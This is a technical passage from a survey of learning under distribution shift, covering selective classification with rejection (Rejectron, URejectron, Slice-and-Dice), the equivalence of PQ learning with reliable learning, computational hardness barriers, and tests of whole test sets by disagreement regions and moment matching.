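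and prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the rejection rate under P is at most ε* and the selective error under Q is at most 2ε*. For the same v, n and δ, the first term is 0.0988 and the second is 0.0005, so ε* is about 0.099. With 100,000 labelled examples and as many test points, the learner has a guarantee of about 10% rejections and 20% errors. Bringing ε* down to 1% takes about 14 million examples of each kind.

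The theorem bounds the error on future inputs only when ε is at least about ε*. Users can set ε higher to accept more errors in return for fewer rejections, but they lose this guarantee if they set it much lower.

Ordinary learning, where P = Q, needs much less data. One standard bound on the expected error of ERM, in the form Kalai and Kanade use, is 2v log₂(3n)/n, or about 0.4% for these values of v and n. This bound is Õ(v/n), so reducing it by a factor of ten takes about ten times as much data, compared with about a hundred times for Rejectron.

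The case of known densities helps explain where the square root comes from. A rule h that fits n training examples has an error of about v/n under P. If the learner knew P and Q and rejected x whenever P(x) < ε · Q(x), its rejection rate would be below ε and its selective error would be at most about v/(nε). The two bounds are equal when ε is about √(v/n). Up to logarithmic factors, Rejectron achieves this rate from samples alone, without knowing P or Q.

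### Why the square root is unavoidable

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that for some classes no PQ learner can do better than order √(v/n). In their example, the inputs are whole numbers, and C contains every rule that assigns 1 to exactly v numbers and 0 to the rest. P is uniform over the first 8n numbers, and Q is uniform over the first k = √(8vn). The true rule's v positives are a random subset of those k numbers.

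With v = 10 and n = 100,000, P covers 800,000 numbers and Q covers the first 2,828, ten of which have label 1. The training sample includes about 12% of the numbers in Q's range. That leaves about 2,500 numbers the learner has never seen, among them roughly nine of the ten positives, and nothing in the data distinguishes these positives from the rest. The learner has three options for the unseen numbers:

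- It can reject them. They make up about 0.3% of P, so the rejection rate is 0.3%.
- It can answer 0. It then gets the unseen positives wrong, which make up about 0.3% of Q.
- It can answer 1, which is wrong on most of Q.

Treating some unseen numbers differently from others doesn't help, since the learner has no information about which are which. The choice of k gives the first two options equal losses, of order √(v/n). Rejecting the numbers Q covers would lose less if there were fewer of them, and answering 0 would lose less if there were more, because positives would be rarer.

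The upper and lower bounds agree on how the total rate of errors and rejections depends on v and n, apart from logarithmic factors. But their constants are far apart. The total in the example is about 0.3%, while Rejectron's limits on errors and rejections add up to about 30%. A learner with much better constants may therefore be possible, or Rejectron may do much better in practice than its guarantee.

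P and Q are the same here whichever rule is true, so even an unlimited supply of unlabelled test points gives the learner no information about the positives. A learner for this class needs on the order of v/ε² *labelled* training examples to keep the sum of selective error and rejection rate below ε.

The example doesn't settle how many test points a PQ learner needs, but Goldwasser and colleagues show that in the batch version with an adversary, the number of test points must also be of order v/ε². With m test points, the adversary picks about v/2 positives and about √(vm) of the original test points with label 0, all of them missing from the training sample. It repeats each of these points equally often and fills the remaining places with a harmless input. The learner can't tell the repeated positives from the repeated zeros. If it rejects them all, it rejects a fraction of about √(v/m)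 of the original test points, and if it answers 0 on all of them, its error is of the same order.

These lower bounds apply when the learner has to limit how often it rejects points from P. Kalai and Kanade avoid the square root by giving each abstention a fixed penalty instead.

### Choosing without any labels

Goldwasser and colleagues' second algorithm, URejectron, chooses the selector from unlabelled training and test inputs. It looks for any two rules c and c′ in C that agree on every training point and disagree on as many accepted test points as possible, rather than comparing alternatives with h. If c and c′ disagree on more than εn accepted test points, the algorithm rejects every input where they differ and searches again; otherwise it stops.

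The proof is nearly the same as Rejectron's. Once labels are available and ERM has produced h, both h and f fit the training data, so they agree on every training point and were a possible pair in every round. If h were wrong on more than εn accepted test points, URejectron would not have stopped. The batch guarantee has the same ε as Rejectron's and holds for every f in C at once, so a hospital could use one selector for several diagnoses on the same scans, as long as C contains the true rule for each. URejectron can also work alongside a separately trained classifier with more than two labels. Goldwasser and colleagues tried a simplified, one-round version of URejectron on handwritten letters.

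The drawback is a harder search. To find the pair, URejectron gives the label 0 to n + 1 copies of each training point and the label 1 to one copy of each accepted test point. It then needs ERM over the class of *disagreement regions*, each of which is the set of inputs where some two rules in C differ. These regions can be more complex than the rules themselves. Two intervals can disagree on two separate stretches of the line, and two halfspaces whose boundaries cross disagree on a pair of opposite wedges. An ERM routine for intervals or halfspaces therefore doesn't solve this problem.

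URejectron may also reject points whose labels the training data already determine. Take the training set with positives between 0.4 and 0.6 and a dense test cluster near 0.9. Rejectron labels the cluster 0, since no interval that fits the training labels can include it. URejectron doesn't use the labels, so it can choose the empty interval for c and a small interval around the cluster for c′. Both label every training point 0 but disagree on the whole cluster, so URejectron rejects it, even though the training labels rule out both intervals.

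## How much computation does rejecting points take if the training data can be anything?

Rejectron relies on ERM, which is NP-hard even for very simple classes, so it is fast only when a fast ERM routine is available. PQ learning itself might be this hard, or Rejectron might use more computation than PQ learning requires.

This section compares rejecting points with two standard learning problems. In both, P = Q, P can be any distribution, and a learner is efficient if its running time is polynomial in d, 1/ε and 1/δ. In *PAC learning* ("probably approximately correct"), some rule in C labels every example correctly, and the learner must find a hypothesis with error at most ε. In *agnostic learning*, the labels can be anything, and the learner must find a hypothesis whose error is within ε of the lowest error that any rule in C attains. ERM solves the agnostic problem given enough examples.

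PQ learning is at least as hard as PAC learning, because running a PQ learner with Q = P and guessing on the points it rejects gives a total error of at most ε + η. It is no harder than ERM, because Rejectron does PQ learning using ERM. The number of examples needed is polynomially related to the VC dimension in all of these models, so the remaining differences are in running time. Kalai and Kanade asked where PQ learning lies between PAC learning and ERM, and proved that it is equivalent to reliable learning.

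### Learning when one kind of error is much worse

Kalai, Kanade and Mansour defined *reliable learning* in 2012 for applications where avoiding one kind of error, either false positives or false negatives, matters far more than avoiding the other. For example, a spam filter that deletes messages should almost never delete a real one, even if that lets more spam through.

Suppose a filter ranks ten messages from 1 to 10. Messages 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6 are spam (label 1) and the rest are real (label 0). Let C be the class of thresholds, which assign label 1 to everything below some number. ERM puts the threshold just above 6, and its only error is deleting message 4. A reliable learner puts it between 3 and 4, so it misses two spam messages but deletes no real ones.

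In general, let D be any distribution over labelled examples (x, y). The false positive rate of h is the probability that h(x) = 1 and y = 0, and the false negative rate is the probability that h(x) = 0 and y = 1. Let opt₊ be the lowest false negative rate among the rules in C that have no false positives, which is 2/10 in the example. A *positive reliable learner* must output, with probability at least 1 − δ, a hypothesis h with

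$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}[h(x)=1,\;y=0]\le\varepsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}[h(x)=0,\;y=1]\le \mathrm{opt}_++\varepsilon .$$

A *negative reliable learner* does the same with the two kinds of error swapped. A class is reliably learnable if both learners exist and run in polynomial time. The definition assumes that C contains the rule that always answers 0 and the rule that always answers 1, so for each kind of error, C has a rule that never makes it.

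Kalai, Kanade and Mansour proved that reliable learning is no harder than agnostic learning. Kanade and Thaler (2014) report in *Distribution-Independent Reliable Learning* that this also holds for each fixed input distribution. In practice, one can approximate a positive reliable learner with an ordinary classifier, either by giving examples with label 0 a very large weight or by answering 1 only where the classifier is most confident.

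### Slice-and-Dice

Kalai and Kanade's algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, replaces Rejectron's ERM calls with calls to reliable learners. It works as follows:

1. Learn h from the labelled training examples. A reliable learner can do this, because the true rule f fits clean labels perfectly and so opt₊ = 0.
2. Slice the inputs into those that h labels 0 and those that h labels 1.
3. In the 0 part, build an artificial data set. Half of it consists of training inputs from this part with their true labels, and half consists of test inputs from this part, all with the label 1.
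4. Run a positive reliable learner on this data to get a rule c₁, and reject every input in the part where c₁ is 1.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with the test inputs that remain. Stop when the part contains at most ε of Q, or when the newest rule covers less than ε/2 of the remaining test inputs.
6. Treat the 1 part in the same way, with the labels swapped and a negative reliable learner.

(If the 0 part has probability below ε under P, the algorithm simply rejects all of it.)

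In the 0 part, nearly all training inputs have label 0 and all test inputs are given label 1, so the reliable learner searches for a region that contains many test inputs and almost no training inputs. The training labels are correct, so the only wrong labels are the 1s given to any test inputs whose true label is 0. The true rule f therefore has no false positives on this data, and its only false negatives are those test inputs.

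Rejectron's artificial data covers the 0 part and the 1 part together, so f can make both kinds of error on it, and each alternative rule must fit all the training labels. In Slice-and-Dice, a rule that rejects inputs in the 0 part can do anything in the 1 part.

### Why the split is necessary

The four-point example from the start of the report shows what goes wrong without slicing. P is uniform over u and −u, Q is uniform over all four points, and a PQ learner for homogeneous halfspaces has to reject only v and −v. If the boundary of a homogeneous halfspace doesn't pass through u and −u, the halfspace contains exactly one of them, because its boundary passes through the origin. Rejecting such a halfspace therefore rejects half of P.

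Now let u = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), and suppose h labels u and v as 1 and labels −u and −v as 0. The 0 part contains only −u and −v. Its artificial data set has half of its weight on −u with label 0 (from the training data), a quarter on −u with label 1, and a quarter on −v with label 1 (both from the test data). The best rule without false positives labels −u as 0 and −v as 1. The halfspace of points whose first coordinate is larger than their second does this, since −1 < 0 at −u and 0 > −1 at −v. Its false negative rate is 1/4, because it labels the test copies of −u as 0 although their label in the data set is 1. The algorithm therefore rejects −v.

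In the next round, −u is the only test input left. Any rule that labels it 1 has a false positive rate of 1/2, so the learner finds nothing more to reject and the algorithm stops. In the 1 part, the algorithm rejects v in the same way. The resulting selective classifier labels u and −u correctly and rejects nothing from P.

### Why Slice-and-Dice works

In the proof for the 0 part with ε = 0.1, every round that doesn't end the loop rejects at least ε/2, or 5%, of the remaining test inputs. After M = (2/ε) ln(1/ε) rounds, or about 46, at most 10% of Q can be left in this part, so the loop must have ended by then.

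To limit the rejection rate, the algorithm runs each reliable learner with an error limit of ε/(2M), about 0.0011. Half of the artificial data comes from P, so in each round the rejected inputs whose true label is 0 make up at most ε/M, or about 0.22%, of P. Over 46 rounds this adds up to at most 10%. The algorithm may also reject inputs in the 0 part whose true label is 1, but these add little to the rejection rate because h got them wrong and h has a small error under P.

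The bound on errors relies on f being in C. In this part, the algorithm outputs 0 on every input it doesn't reject, so it makes errors only where f is 1. If f were 1 on a large share of the remaining test inputs, f itself would be a rule without false positives that covers this share, so the reliable learner would have to return a rule that covers nearly as much. Therefore, when the newest rule covers less than ε/2 of the remaining test inputs, f can be 1 on at most ε/2 + ε/M of them, which is about 5.2% here.

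To get the full PQ guarantee, Kalai and Kanade run both parts with smaller limits and reject every input that either part rejects. The algorithm as described needs exact probabilities in a few places, but estimates from samples are good enough if the constants change slightly.

Slice-and-Dice can reject more test points than Rejectron. In the earlier interval example with positive training points between 0.4 and 0.6, Rejectron outputs 0 on the dense test cluster near 0.9. In Slice-and-Dice, the positive training points lie in the other part, so the reliable learner finds a small interval that surrounds the cluster and contains no training points, and the algorithm rejects the cluster. The PQ guarantee permits this because this interval has little probability under P.

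### From PQ learning back to reliable learning

One might hope to weaken the requirement further and build a PQ learner from something easier than a reliable learner. Kalai and Kanade rule this out by showing that any PQ learner can do reliable learning. The construction for positive reliable learning takes arbitrary labelled examples and works as follows:

1. Use the inputs with label 0 as the training set. All of its labels are 0.
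2. Use the inputs with label 1 as the test set, and hide their labels.
3. Run the PQ learner to get h and a selector.
4. Output 0 where h answers 0. Output 1 where h answers 1 or the selector rejects.

A PQ learner needs some true rule in C that fits the training labels. Let this rule be c*, the one that attains opt₊. It has no false positives, so it labels the whole training set 0, as required. The construction works without knowledge of c*.

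A false positive is an input with label 0 that the selector rejects or h labels 1. The rejection rate under P limits how many inputs of this kind the selector rejects. Mixing inputs from P into the test sample, as described earlier, also limits how many h labels 1. A false negative is an input with label 1 where h answers 0. Either c* also gives this input the label 0, which happens with probability at most opt₊, or h gives a wrong answer under Q, which happens with probability at most ε. (If one of the two labels is very rare, the learner can output a constant instead.)

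PQ learning and reliable learning are therefore equally hard, up to polynomial factors. In the PQ problems that this construction produces, every training label is 0, so learning h is trivial and the only difficulty is deciding what to reject.

### Easier than agnostic learning: parities

A *parity* is a rule that labels an input 1 if an odd number of the bits in a fixed subset are 1, and 0 otherwise. Kalai and Kanade give a short algorithm that PQ learns parities. Adding two inputs bit by bit, modulo 2, also adds their labels modulo 2. If the training data contains 110 with label 1 and 011 with label 0, then their sum 101 must have label 1, even if the learner has never seen it. The input 100 isn't a sum of training inputs. Two parities fit the data, one using only the first bit and the other using the second and third, and they disagree on 100.

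The algorithm therefore labels every input that is a sum of training inputs and rejects all others. Gaussian elimination finds the sums and their labels quickly. The labels are correct whatever Q is, so this learner, like the one for thresholds, doesn't need test inputs.

It also rejects little of P. With enough training examples, every parity that fits them has an error of at most ε/2 under P. On any input outside the sums, exactly half of these parities are wrong, so their average error is at least half the probability that P gives to such inputs. That probability is therefore at most ε.

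With noisy labels, a single wrong label can make every sum that includes it wrong. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for learning parities with noise, and the security of several cryptographic systems depends on there being none. If no such algorithm exists, parities can be learned efficiently in the PQ model but not in the agnostic model.

*Majorities* give weaker evidence of the same kind. Kalai and Kanade cite an algorithm by Kanade and Thaler that reliably learns majorities on d-bit inputs in time 2 to the power of about √d, while the known agnostic algorithms take time exponential in d. Neither running time is polynomial, but the equivalence implies that majorities can be PQ learned in the smaller time, up to polynomial factors.

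### Harder than PAC learning: conjunctions and halfspaces

A *conjunction* labels an input 1 if every condition on a list holds, for example "fever and cough and not vaccinated". Conjunctions are among the easiest classes to PAC learn. A *DNF formula* labels an input 1 if at least one of several conjunctions holds. Whether an efficient algorithm can PAC learn DNF formulas has been an open question since Valiant introduced PAC learning in 1984.

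Kalai and Kanade observe that an efficient PQ learner for conjunctions would settle this question. Suppose a DNF formula with ten conjunctions labels half of the inputs 1. Each conjunction is 0 wherever the formula is 0, so none has false positives. Together they cover all the positives, so at least one covers at least a tenth of them. By the equivalence, a PQ learner for conjunctions gives a positive reliable learner for conjunctions, which must then find a hypothesis that has almost no false positives and covers about a tenth of the positives. Its error is about 45%, slightly better than the 50% from guessing. *Boosting*, a standard technique, combines many such weak hypotheses, trained on reweighted data, into an accurate one.

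For conjunctions, only positive reliable learning is hard. A negative reliable learner is easy to build because positive examples alone are enough to learn a conjunction.

Conjunctions are also halfspaces, since "these five bits are all 1" means that their sum is at least 5. A PQ learner for halfspaces would therefore also give a PAC learner for DNF formulas. In 2026 Klivans and colleagues added a second barrier, which comes from *intersections* of halfspaces, where a point has label 1 only if it lies in all of them. The points outside an intersection of k halfspaces form a union of k other halfspaces, so the argument for DNF formulas works again with halfspaces in place of conjunctions. It follows that PQ learning halfspaces with error ε is at least as hard as PAC learning an intersection of about 1/ε halfspaces. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm even for two. Under suitable cryptographic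 assumptions, learning an intersection of polynomially many halfspaces takes close to exponential time. (The same paper carries these barriers over to TDS learning.)

Assuming that all inputs are some distance from the boundary doesn't help. For conjunctions of d bits, every input already lies at least 1 over a polynomial in d away from the boundary, and the DNF barrier still applies.

Some of these statements are theorems and others are conjectures about hardness:

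| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| PQ learning and reliable learning are equally hard, up to polynomial factors | Theorem |
| Agnostic learning of a class gives reliable learning of it, which gives PAC learning | Theorem |
| An efficient algorithm PQ learns parities | Theorem |
| No efficient algorithm agnostically learns parities | Conjecture |
| PQ learning of conjunctions or halfspaces gives PAC learning of DNF formulas | Theorem |
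| No efficient algorithm PAC learns DNF formulas | Conjecture |

PQ learning is strictly harder than PAC learning if the conjecture about DNF formulas is true, and strictly easier than agnostic learning if the one about parities is true. Other researchers have derived the hardness of learning DNF formulas from a conjecture about random logic formulas, but that conjecture is also unproven. Proving either of the first two conjectures would also prove that P ≠ NP, because ERM for these classes would be efficient if P = NP.

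### Asking for labels before the test set arrives

One way around the barrier for halfspaces is to assume that P has a known form, such as a Gaussian. Klivans and colleagues found another, which assumes nothing about P or Q. Their learner can make *membership queries*, in which it picks any input, including an invented one, and gets its true label. It must make all its queries before it sees the test set. With these queries, it PQ learns halfspaces in time polynomial in d, 1/ε and log(1/δ).

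The algorithm works with homogeneous halfspaces, which label x by the sign of w · x, where w is the *normal vector*. Any other halfspace becomes homogeneous if we add a coordinate that is always 1 and whose weight is the hyperplane's offset. We can take w to have length 1, and we can also scale every input to length 1 because changing the length of x doesn't change its label. The *margin* of x is then |w · x|, its distance from the boundary.

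To estimate w, the learner draws random points from a normal distribution centred on the origin, which does not depend on P, and queries their labels. It adds up the points with label 1, subtracts the points with label 0, and divides by the number of points. The parts of the points perpendicular to w cancel out on average, while the parts along w always add up. If each coordinate has variance π/2, the average converges to w.

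Let γ be the margin we want to handle (not the error limit of tolerant TDS learning). The learner makes enough queries to get an estimate ŵ within γ/3 of w, and answers on x only if |ŵ · x| is at least 2γ/3. With γ = 0.3, the estimate is within 0.1 of w, and the learner answers where the estimated margin is at least 0.2. Since x has length 1, ŵ · x differs from w · x by at most 0.1. For example, if ŵ · x = 0.25, then w · x lies between 0.15 and 0.35, so the label is certainly 1. If ŵ · x = −0.05, then w · x lies between −0.15 and 0.05, so its sign is uncertain and the learner rejects x. In general:

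- If the true margin is at least 0.3, the estimated margin is at least 0.2, and the learner answers correctly.
- If the true margin is between 0.1 and 0.3, the learner either answers correctly or rejects.
- If the true margin is below 0.1, the learner rejects.

The learner never gives a wrong answer as long as the estimate is accurate enough. For ten coordinates and a failure probability of 1%, the paper's formula gives about 1.5 million queries. This number is very conservative, since 5,000 queries give a typical error of about 0.05.

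### Making the margins large enough

The margin step is useless if all of P lies very close to the boundary. Suppose the training inputs are (10, 0.1), (10, −0.1), (−10, 0.1) and (−10, −0.1), and the sign of the second coordinate determines the label. If we scale these points to length 1, each has a margin of about 0.01. But if we first multiply the second coordinate by 100, the points become (±10, ±10), and after scaling each margin is about 0.71.

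A *Forster transform* does this for general sets of points. It is an invertible linear map A that, after we scale each mapped point to length 1, leaves the points spread evenly in all directions. This means that for every unit vector u, the average of (u · x)² over the new points x is close to 1/d. The learner can compute A without knowing w, because A depends only on the inputs.

After the transform, the labels are still given by a homogeneous halfspace, but with a different normal vector. The learner can get the label of a point z in the new space by querying A⁻¹z in the original space.

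Suppose the averages are at least 1/(2d), which is accurate enough. Then, for any normal vector w, at least a fraction 1/(4d) of the points have a margin of at least 1/(2√d). If fewer did, they would contribute less than 1/(4d) to the average of (w · x)², because no square exceeds 1. The other points would also contribute less than 1/(4d), so the total would be below the assumed 1/(2d).

Sometimes no such map exists. If 90% of the points in a plane lie on one line through the origin, every linear map keeps them on one line, so none can spread them out. The algorithm then finds a subspace of some dimension k that contains more than a k/d fraction of the points. It works inside this subspace, and moves to a smaller one if the same problem comes up again.

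The whole algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Apply a Forster transform to the training inputs that still have no answer, moving to a subspace if necessary.
2. Use queries to estimate the normal vector in the new space.
3. Answer on the points with a large enough estimated margin, and keep the others for the next round.

In each round, the learner answers at least 1/(4d) of the remaining training inputs. This also holds in a subspace, because the subspace contains more than its share of the points and the learner answers a larger fraction of them. With ten coordinates, the learner answers at least 2.5% of the remaining inputs per round, so at most 1% remain after about 185 rounds. For a new input, the learner goes through the rounds in order and uses the first one that gives an answer, or rejects the input if none does. With enough training examples, the rejection rate on fresh inputs from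 P is close to the rate on the training set.

This guarantee is stronger than PQ learning requires. The learner doesn't use the test set, and with probability at least 1 − δ, all its answers are correct. An adversary who knows the finished classifier can then cause rejections but not errors.

The drawback is that the learner queries points that don't resemble real data. Earlier work proved that learners with this stronger guarantee need exponentially many queries, but that proof applies only when all queries stay within a ball of fixed radius. The new algorithm has no such restriction. After the extra coordinate is added, a query at (x, c) is a query about the original input x/c, which can be arbitrarily far away when c is small. A radiologist can't say whether an image of random noise shows a broken rib, so the method is better suited to cases where a program or simulation supplies the labels.

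### Why queries don't help in a related model

Klivans and colleagues contrast their result with a negative one about *testable agnostic learning*, the model that inspired TDS learning. This model has no distribution shift. The learner receives examples with arbitrary labels and must either reject them or output a hypothesis whose error is within ε of the best rule in C. It must accept them if the inputs follow a particular distribution, such as the uniform one.

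*Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* (Lange and Qiao, 2025) proves that a testable learner with queries can be at most polynomially faster than an ordinary agnostic learner that uses only random examples from the distribution being tested for. Queries often help more when the learner doesn't have to test the distribution. For example, under the uniform distribution, rules that depend on only k of n bits take time poly(n) · 2^O(k) to learn with queries, whereas with random examples alone the time is believed to grow like n to a power proportional to k.

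The proof replaces the answers to the queries with coin flips. Suppose we have uniform random inputs and want to know whether their labels follow a rule in C or are noise. We pick a random function r, answer every query according to r, and give the learner only the examples whose label agrees with r, about half of them. If the labels are noise, the remaining inputs are still uniform, so the learner has to accept, and its hypothesis will be wrong on about half of the held-out examples. If the labels follow a rule in C, that rule fits all the remaining examples, so the learner must either find a hypothesis with low error or reject. We can therefore distinguish the two cases by what the learner does, even though the queries gave it no real information. An earlier result turns any method for distinguishing rules in C from noise into an agnostic learner that needs only random examples.

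This argument fails for PQ learning of halfspaces because one halfspace must fit every label, including those of invented inputs, and random answers would violate this requirement. But in the agnostic model, labels far from the data can be anything, so they may give no information about the labels that matter.

Klivans and colleagues present the contrast as a separation between testable learning and learning with distribution shift. But the two results also differ in whether the labels are clean, which may explain the contrast just as well. Lange and Qiao note that, even without shift, queries make PAC learning strictly more powerful under standard cryptographic assumptions but don't help distribution-free agnostic learning.

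Queries may still help in testable learning. Lange and Qiao compare it with ordinary agnostic learning, which can be easier than testable learning without queries. Queries could therefore close part of that gap, though Lange and Qiao conjecture that they don't. Queries can also improve the form of the output. In *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026) use them to build testable learners for halfspaces and decision trees that output a rule from C itself, whereas earlier testable learners generally output a polynomial-based classifier outside C. With random examples alone, their method still returns a rule from C, but that rule's error can be up to three times that of the best rule, plus ε.

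## How can a learner decide whether to trust a whole test set?

If running time didn't matter, a TDS learner could estimate the discrepancy distance between P and Q and reject the test set if the distance is large. In the realizable setting λ = 0, so a small discrepancy guarantees a low error under Q, and if Q = P the discrepancy is zero. But computing the discrepancy is too slow, even for halfspaces.

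Klivans and colleagues give two faster tests, one that counts test points with uncertain labels and one that compares averages. Both assume that P has a known form, such as a Gaussian. In this section, the labels are +1 and −1.

### Counting points with uncertain labels

The discrepancy involves all pairs of rules in C, but the training data eliminates most of them. The rules that remain plausible after training are all close to h under P. The *disagreement region* is the set of inputs on which at least two plausible rules differ. The concept comes from active learning, where a learner chooses which labels to ask for. Outside this region h must be right. The learner can therefore count the test points inside it and reject the test set if there are too many.

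For homogeneous halfspaces and a standard Gaussian P (independent coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1), the test works as follows:

1. Find a halfspace that fits the training data, and call its normal vector ŵ. With enough examples, ŵ is within r = ε^(3/2)/(10√d) of the true normal vector w.
2. Call a test point x uncertain if two unit vectors within r of ŵ give it different labels. This can happen only if |ŵ · x| is at most r times the length of x.
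3. Reject the test set if more than 3ε/4 of its points are uncertain. Otherwise output the halfspace with normal vector ŵ.

With d = 10 and ε = 0.1, r is 0.001. The learner accepts a test set of 10,000 points if at most 750 of them are uncertain. It labels all the other points correctly, so it makes at most 750 errors. That is an error rate of at most 3ε/4 on the sample, and the remaining ε/4 allows for the difference between the sample and Q. If Q = P, only about 0.2% of the points are uncertain, so the learner accepts.

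The learner needs a more accurate ŵ here than in ordinary learning. A single halfspace whose normal vector is at an angle of 0.001 from ŵ differs from h on only about 0.03% of P. But different plausible halfspaces differ from h in different places, and together these places cover about seven times as much of P. This factor grows like √d. The test therefore needs on the order of (d/ε)^(3/2) labelled examples, up to logarithmic factors, compared with d/ε when there is no shift.

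The same region can also define a pointwise selector, which refuses uncertain points and accepts all others. In this example, it rejects about 0.2% of P. As long as ŵ is accurate enough, every accepted point is labeled correctly, whatever Q is. The halfspace learner with membership queries works on the same principle. Suppose 1,000 of a hospital's 10,000 scans are uncertain. The whole-set test rejects all 10,000, because 10% is more than 7.5%, while the selector rejects only the uncertain scans and labels the other 9,000 correctly.

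### When the uncertain region covers half of P

The disagreement test fails for halfspaces whose boundary is far from the origin. Suppose d = 100 and the true rule labels x as +1 only if w · x is at least 10. Such a halfspace has probability below 10⁻²³ under P, so every training label will be −1 and the learner can't infer the direction of w from the data. Any point more than 10 from the origin lies inside some halfspaces of this kind and outside others. Nearly half the points drawn from P are that far out, so the test would reject even when Q = P. Shrinking the disagreement region enough takes a number of training examples exponential in d.

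In this example, always answering −1 is almost perfect under P. The learner only has to check that Q doesn't put many points beyond the unknown boundary. By Markov's inequality, for every unit vector w and every τ > 0,

$$\Pr_{x\sim Q}[w\cdot x\ge\tau]\;\le\;\frac{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\left[(w\cdot x)^4\right]}{\tau^4}.$$

Under P, the average of (w · x)⁴ is 3 in every direction. If the same holds for Q, at most 3/10⁴, or 0.03%, of Q can lie beyond the boundary, whichever direction it is in.

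The learner can check this without knowing w. Multiplying out (w · x)⁴ gives a sum of products of four coordinates, such as x₁²x₂x₃, with coefficients that depend only on w. The average of such a product is a *moment*, and its degree is the number of factors. If all degree-4 moments are the same under P and Q, then the average of (w · x)⁴ is 3 in every direction.

The full learner for halfspaces combines the two tests. If almost all training labels are the same, it compares moments up to a degree of order log(1/ε) and always predicts the common label. Otherwise, the boundary is close enough to the origin for the learner to estimate its direction and offset accurately, and the learner uses the disagreement test.

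### Moment matching

Klivans and colleagues also use moments alone, which works for many other classes. Their algorithm has a parameter k:

1. For every product of up to 2k coordinates, compute the average over the test set. Reject if any average differs from its value under P by more than a small tolerance.
2. Otherwise, fit a polynomial p of degree at most k to the training labels by least squares, and label each input by the sign of p.

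With ten coordinates and k = 2, the learner compares 1,000 averages. The running time is d^O(k).

The training data only shows that p is accurate under P. The proof extends this to Q by using the fact that the squared difference of two polynomials is also a polynomial. For example, the squared difference between 2x and x² is 4x² − 4x³ + x⁴, and its average depends only on the second, third and fourth moments. For a standard Gaussian, these are 1, 0 and 3, so the average is 4 − 0 + 3 = 7. It is also 7 for any other distribution with these moments. In general, if P and Q have the same moments up to degree 2k, the average squared difference between two polynomials of degree k is the same under both.

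Two distributions can have several matching moments and still be very different. Suppose Q takes the value 0 with probability 2/3 and the values √3 and −√3 with probability 1/6 each. Its first five moments match those of a standard Gaussian, so with one coordinate and k = 2 the learner would accept it, even though its total variation distance from the Gaussian is 1.

### Where sandwiching comes in

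The true rule f isn't a polynomial, so the argument so far doesn't apply to the difference between f and p. A polynomial that approximates f well on average under P might be far from f on the inputs that Q produces. The proof therefore uses two polynomials of degree k that *sandwich* f, meaning p_down(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ p_up(x) for every input x, including those that P never produces. The average of (p_up − p_down)² under P must also be small. Together, these two conditions are called L2 sandwiching.

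Write ‖q‖ for the square root of the average of q² under Q. Since f lies between the two polynomials everywhere, it is never further from p_down than p_up is. Therefore

$$\|f-p\|\;\le\;\|f-p_{\text{down}}\|+\|p_{\text{down}}-p\|\;\le\;\|p_{\text{up}}-p_{\text{down}}\|+\|p_{\text{down}}-p\|.$$

Both terms on the right involve only polynomials, so they are about the same under P as under Q. Under P, the first is small by assumption, and the second is small because p_down and p are both close to f. So the average of (f − p)² is small under Q. Wherever the sign of p is wrong, (f − p)² is at least 1, so this average is an upper bound on the error rate.

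Decision trees have simple sandwiching polynomials. A decision tree checks one coordinate at a time and follows a branch until it reaches a leaf with a label. Suppose the inputs are d random bits and the tree has 100 leaves. Cutting the tree off after 20 checks and labeling every cut branch +1 gives p_up, and labeling them −1 instead gives p_down. Both are polynomials of degree at most 20 because each makes at most 20 checks on any input. A random input reaches any given cut with probability 2⁻²⁰, and there are at most 100 cuts, so the two polynomials differ on at most about 0.01% of inputs. For a tree of size s, a degree of order log(s/ε) is enough.

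Earlier work on testable agnostic learning needed only L1 sandwiching, where the average of p_up − p_down is small, rather than the average of its square. L1 sandwiching shows that some low-degree polynomial has low error on the tested distribution, and the learner can find one by fitting labelled data from that distribution. A TDS learner has no labels from Q, so it has to fit a polynomial under P and transfer its error to Q. Matching moments doesn't fix the average of an absolute difference, because an absolute difference isn't a polynomial. For the three-point distribution above, the average of |x| is about 0.58, compared with 0.80 for the Gaussian.

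Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, extend whole-set tests to neural networks that predict numbers instead of labels. They replace the sandwich with a polynomial that is close to the network's output everywhere within a ball, and use a moment test to check that test points outside the ball add little error. This works because the network's output changes gradually, while a halfspace jumps from −1 to +1 at its boundary.

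### Running times

In their 2024 paper, Klivans and colleagues obtain these running times:

| Class | P | Test | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homogeneous halfspaces | Gaussian | disagreement region | polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| All halfspaces | Gaussian | both tests combined | d^O(log(1/ε)) |
| All halfspaces | Gaussian or uniform bits | moment matching | d^Õ(1/ε²) |
| Decision trees of size s | uniform bits | moment matching | d^O(log(s/ε)) |

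The first two rows are for the realizable setting. Moment matching also works in the agnostic setting, but it is slower for halfspaces because approximating one takes a polynomial of degree about 1/ε².

### Harder than learning without shift

A TDS learner has no labels from Q, so it can't check its hypothesis on Q directly, and for some classes this makes the problem much harder than ordinary learning. One example is the class of *monotone functions* on d bits, where changing a bit from −1 to +1 never changes the label from +1 to −1. If P is uniform and there is no shift, algorithms can learn these functions in time about 2^√d for a fixed ε, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. Klivans and colleagues prove that when d is large enough, a TDS learner with ε and δ of at most 0.1 needs at least 2^(0.04d) training examples or at least that many test points.

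To see why, let d = 1,000 and give the learner 2⁴⁰ examples of each kind, about a trillion. Consider two cases:

- Q = P, and the true rule labels everything −1.
- Someone draws a set S of 2¹⁰⁰ random inputs, and Q is uniform over S. The true rule labels x as +1 if some z in S has no bit larger than the corresponding bit of x, and −1 otherwise. This rule is monotone, and every test point has label +1.

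The learner must accept and answer −1 on at least 90% of Q in the first case, and reject or answer +1 on at least 90% of Q in the second, but it receives almost exactly the same data in both. A random x is at least as large as a random z in any one bit with probability 3/4, and in all 1,000 bits with probability (3/4)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2⁻⁴¹⁵. There are only 2¹⁴⁰ pairs of a training input and a point in S, so almost certainly all training labels are −1 in the second case too. The test points could reveal S only by repeating, and the chance of any repeat is at most 2⁸⁰/2¹⁰⁰, about one in a million.

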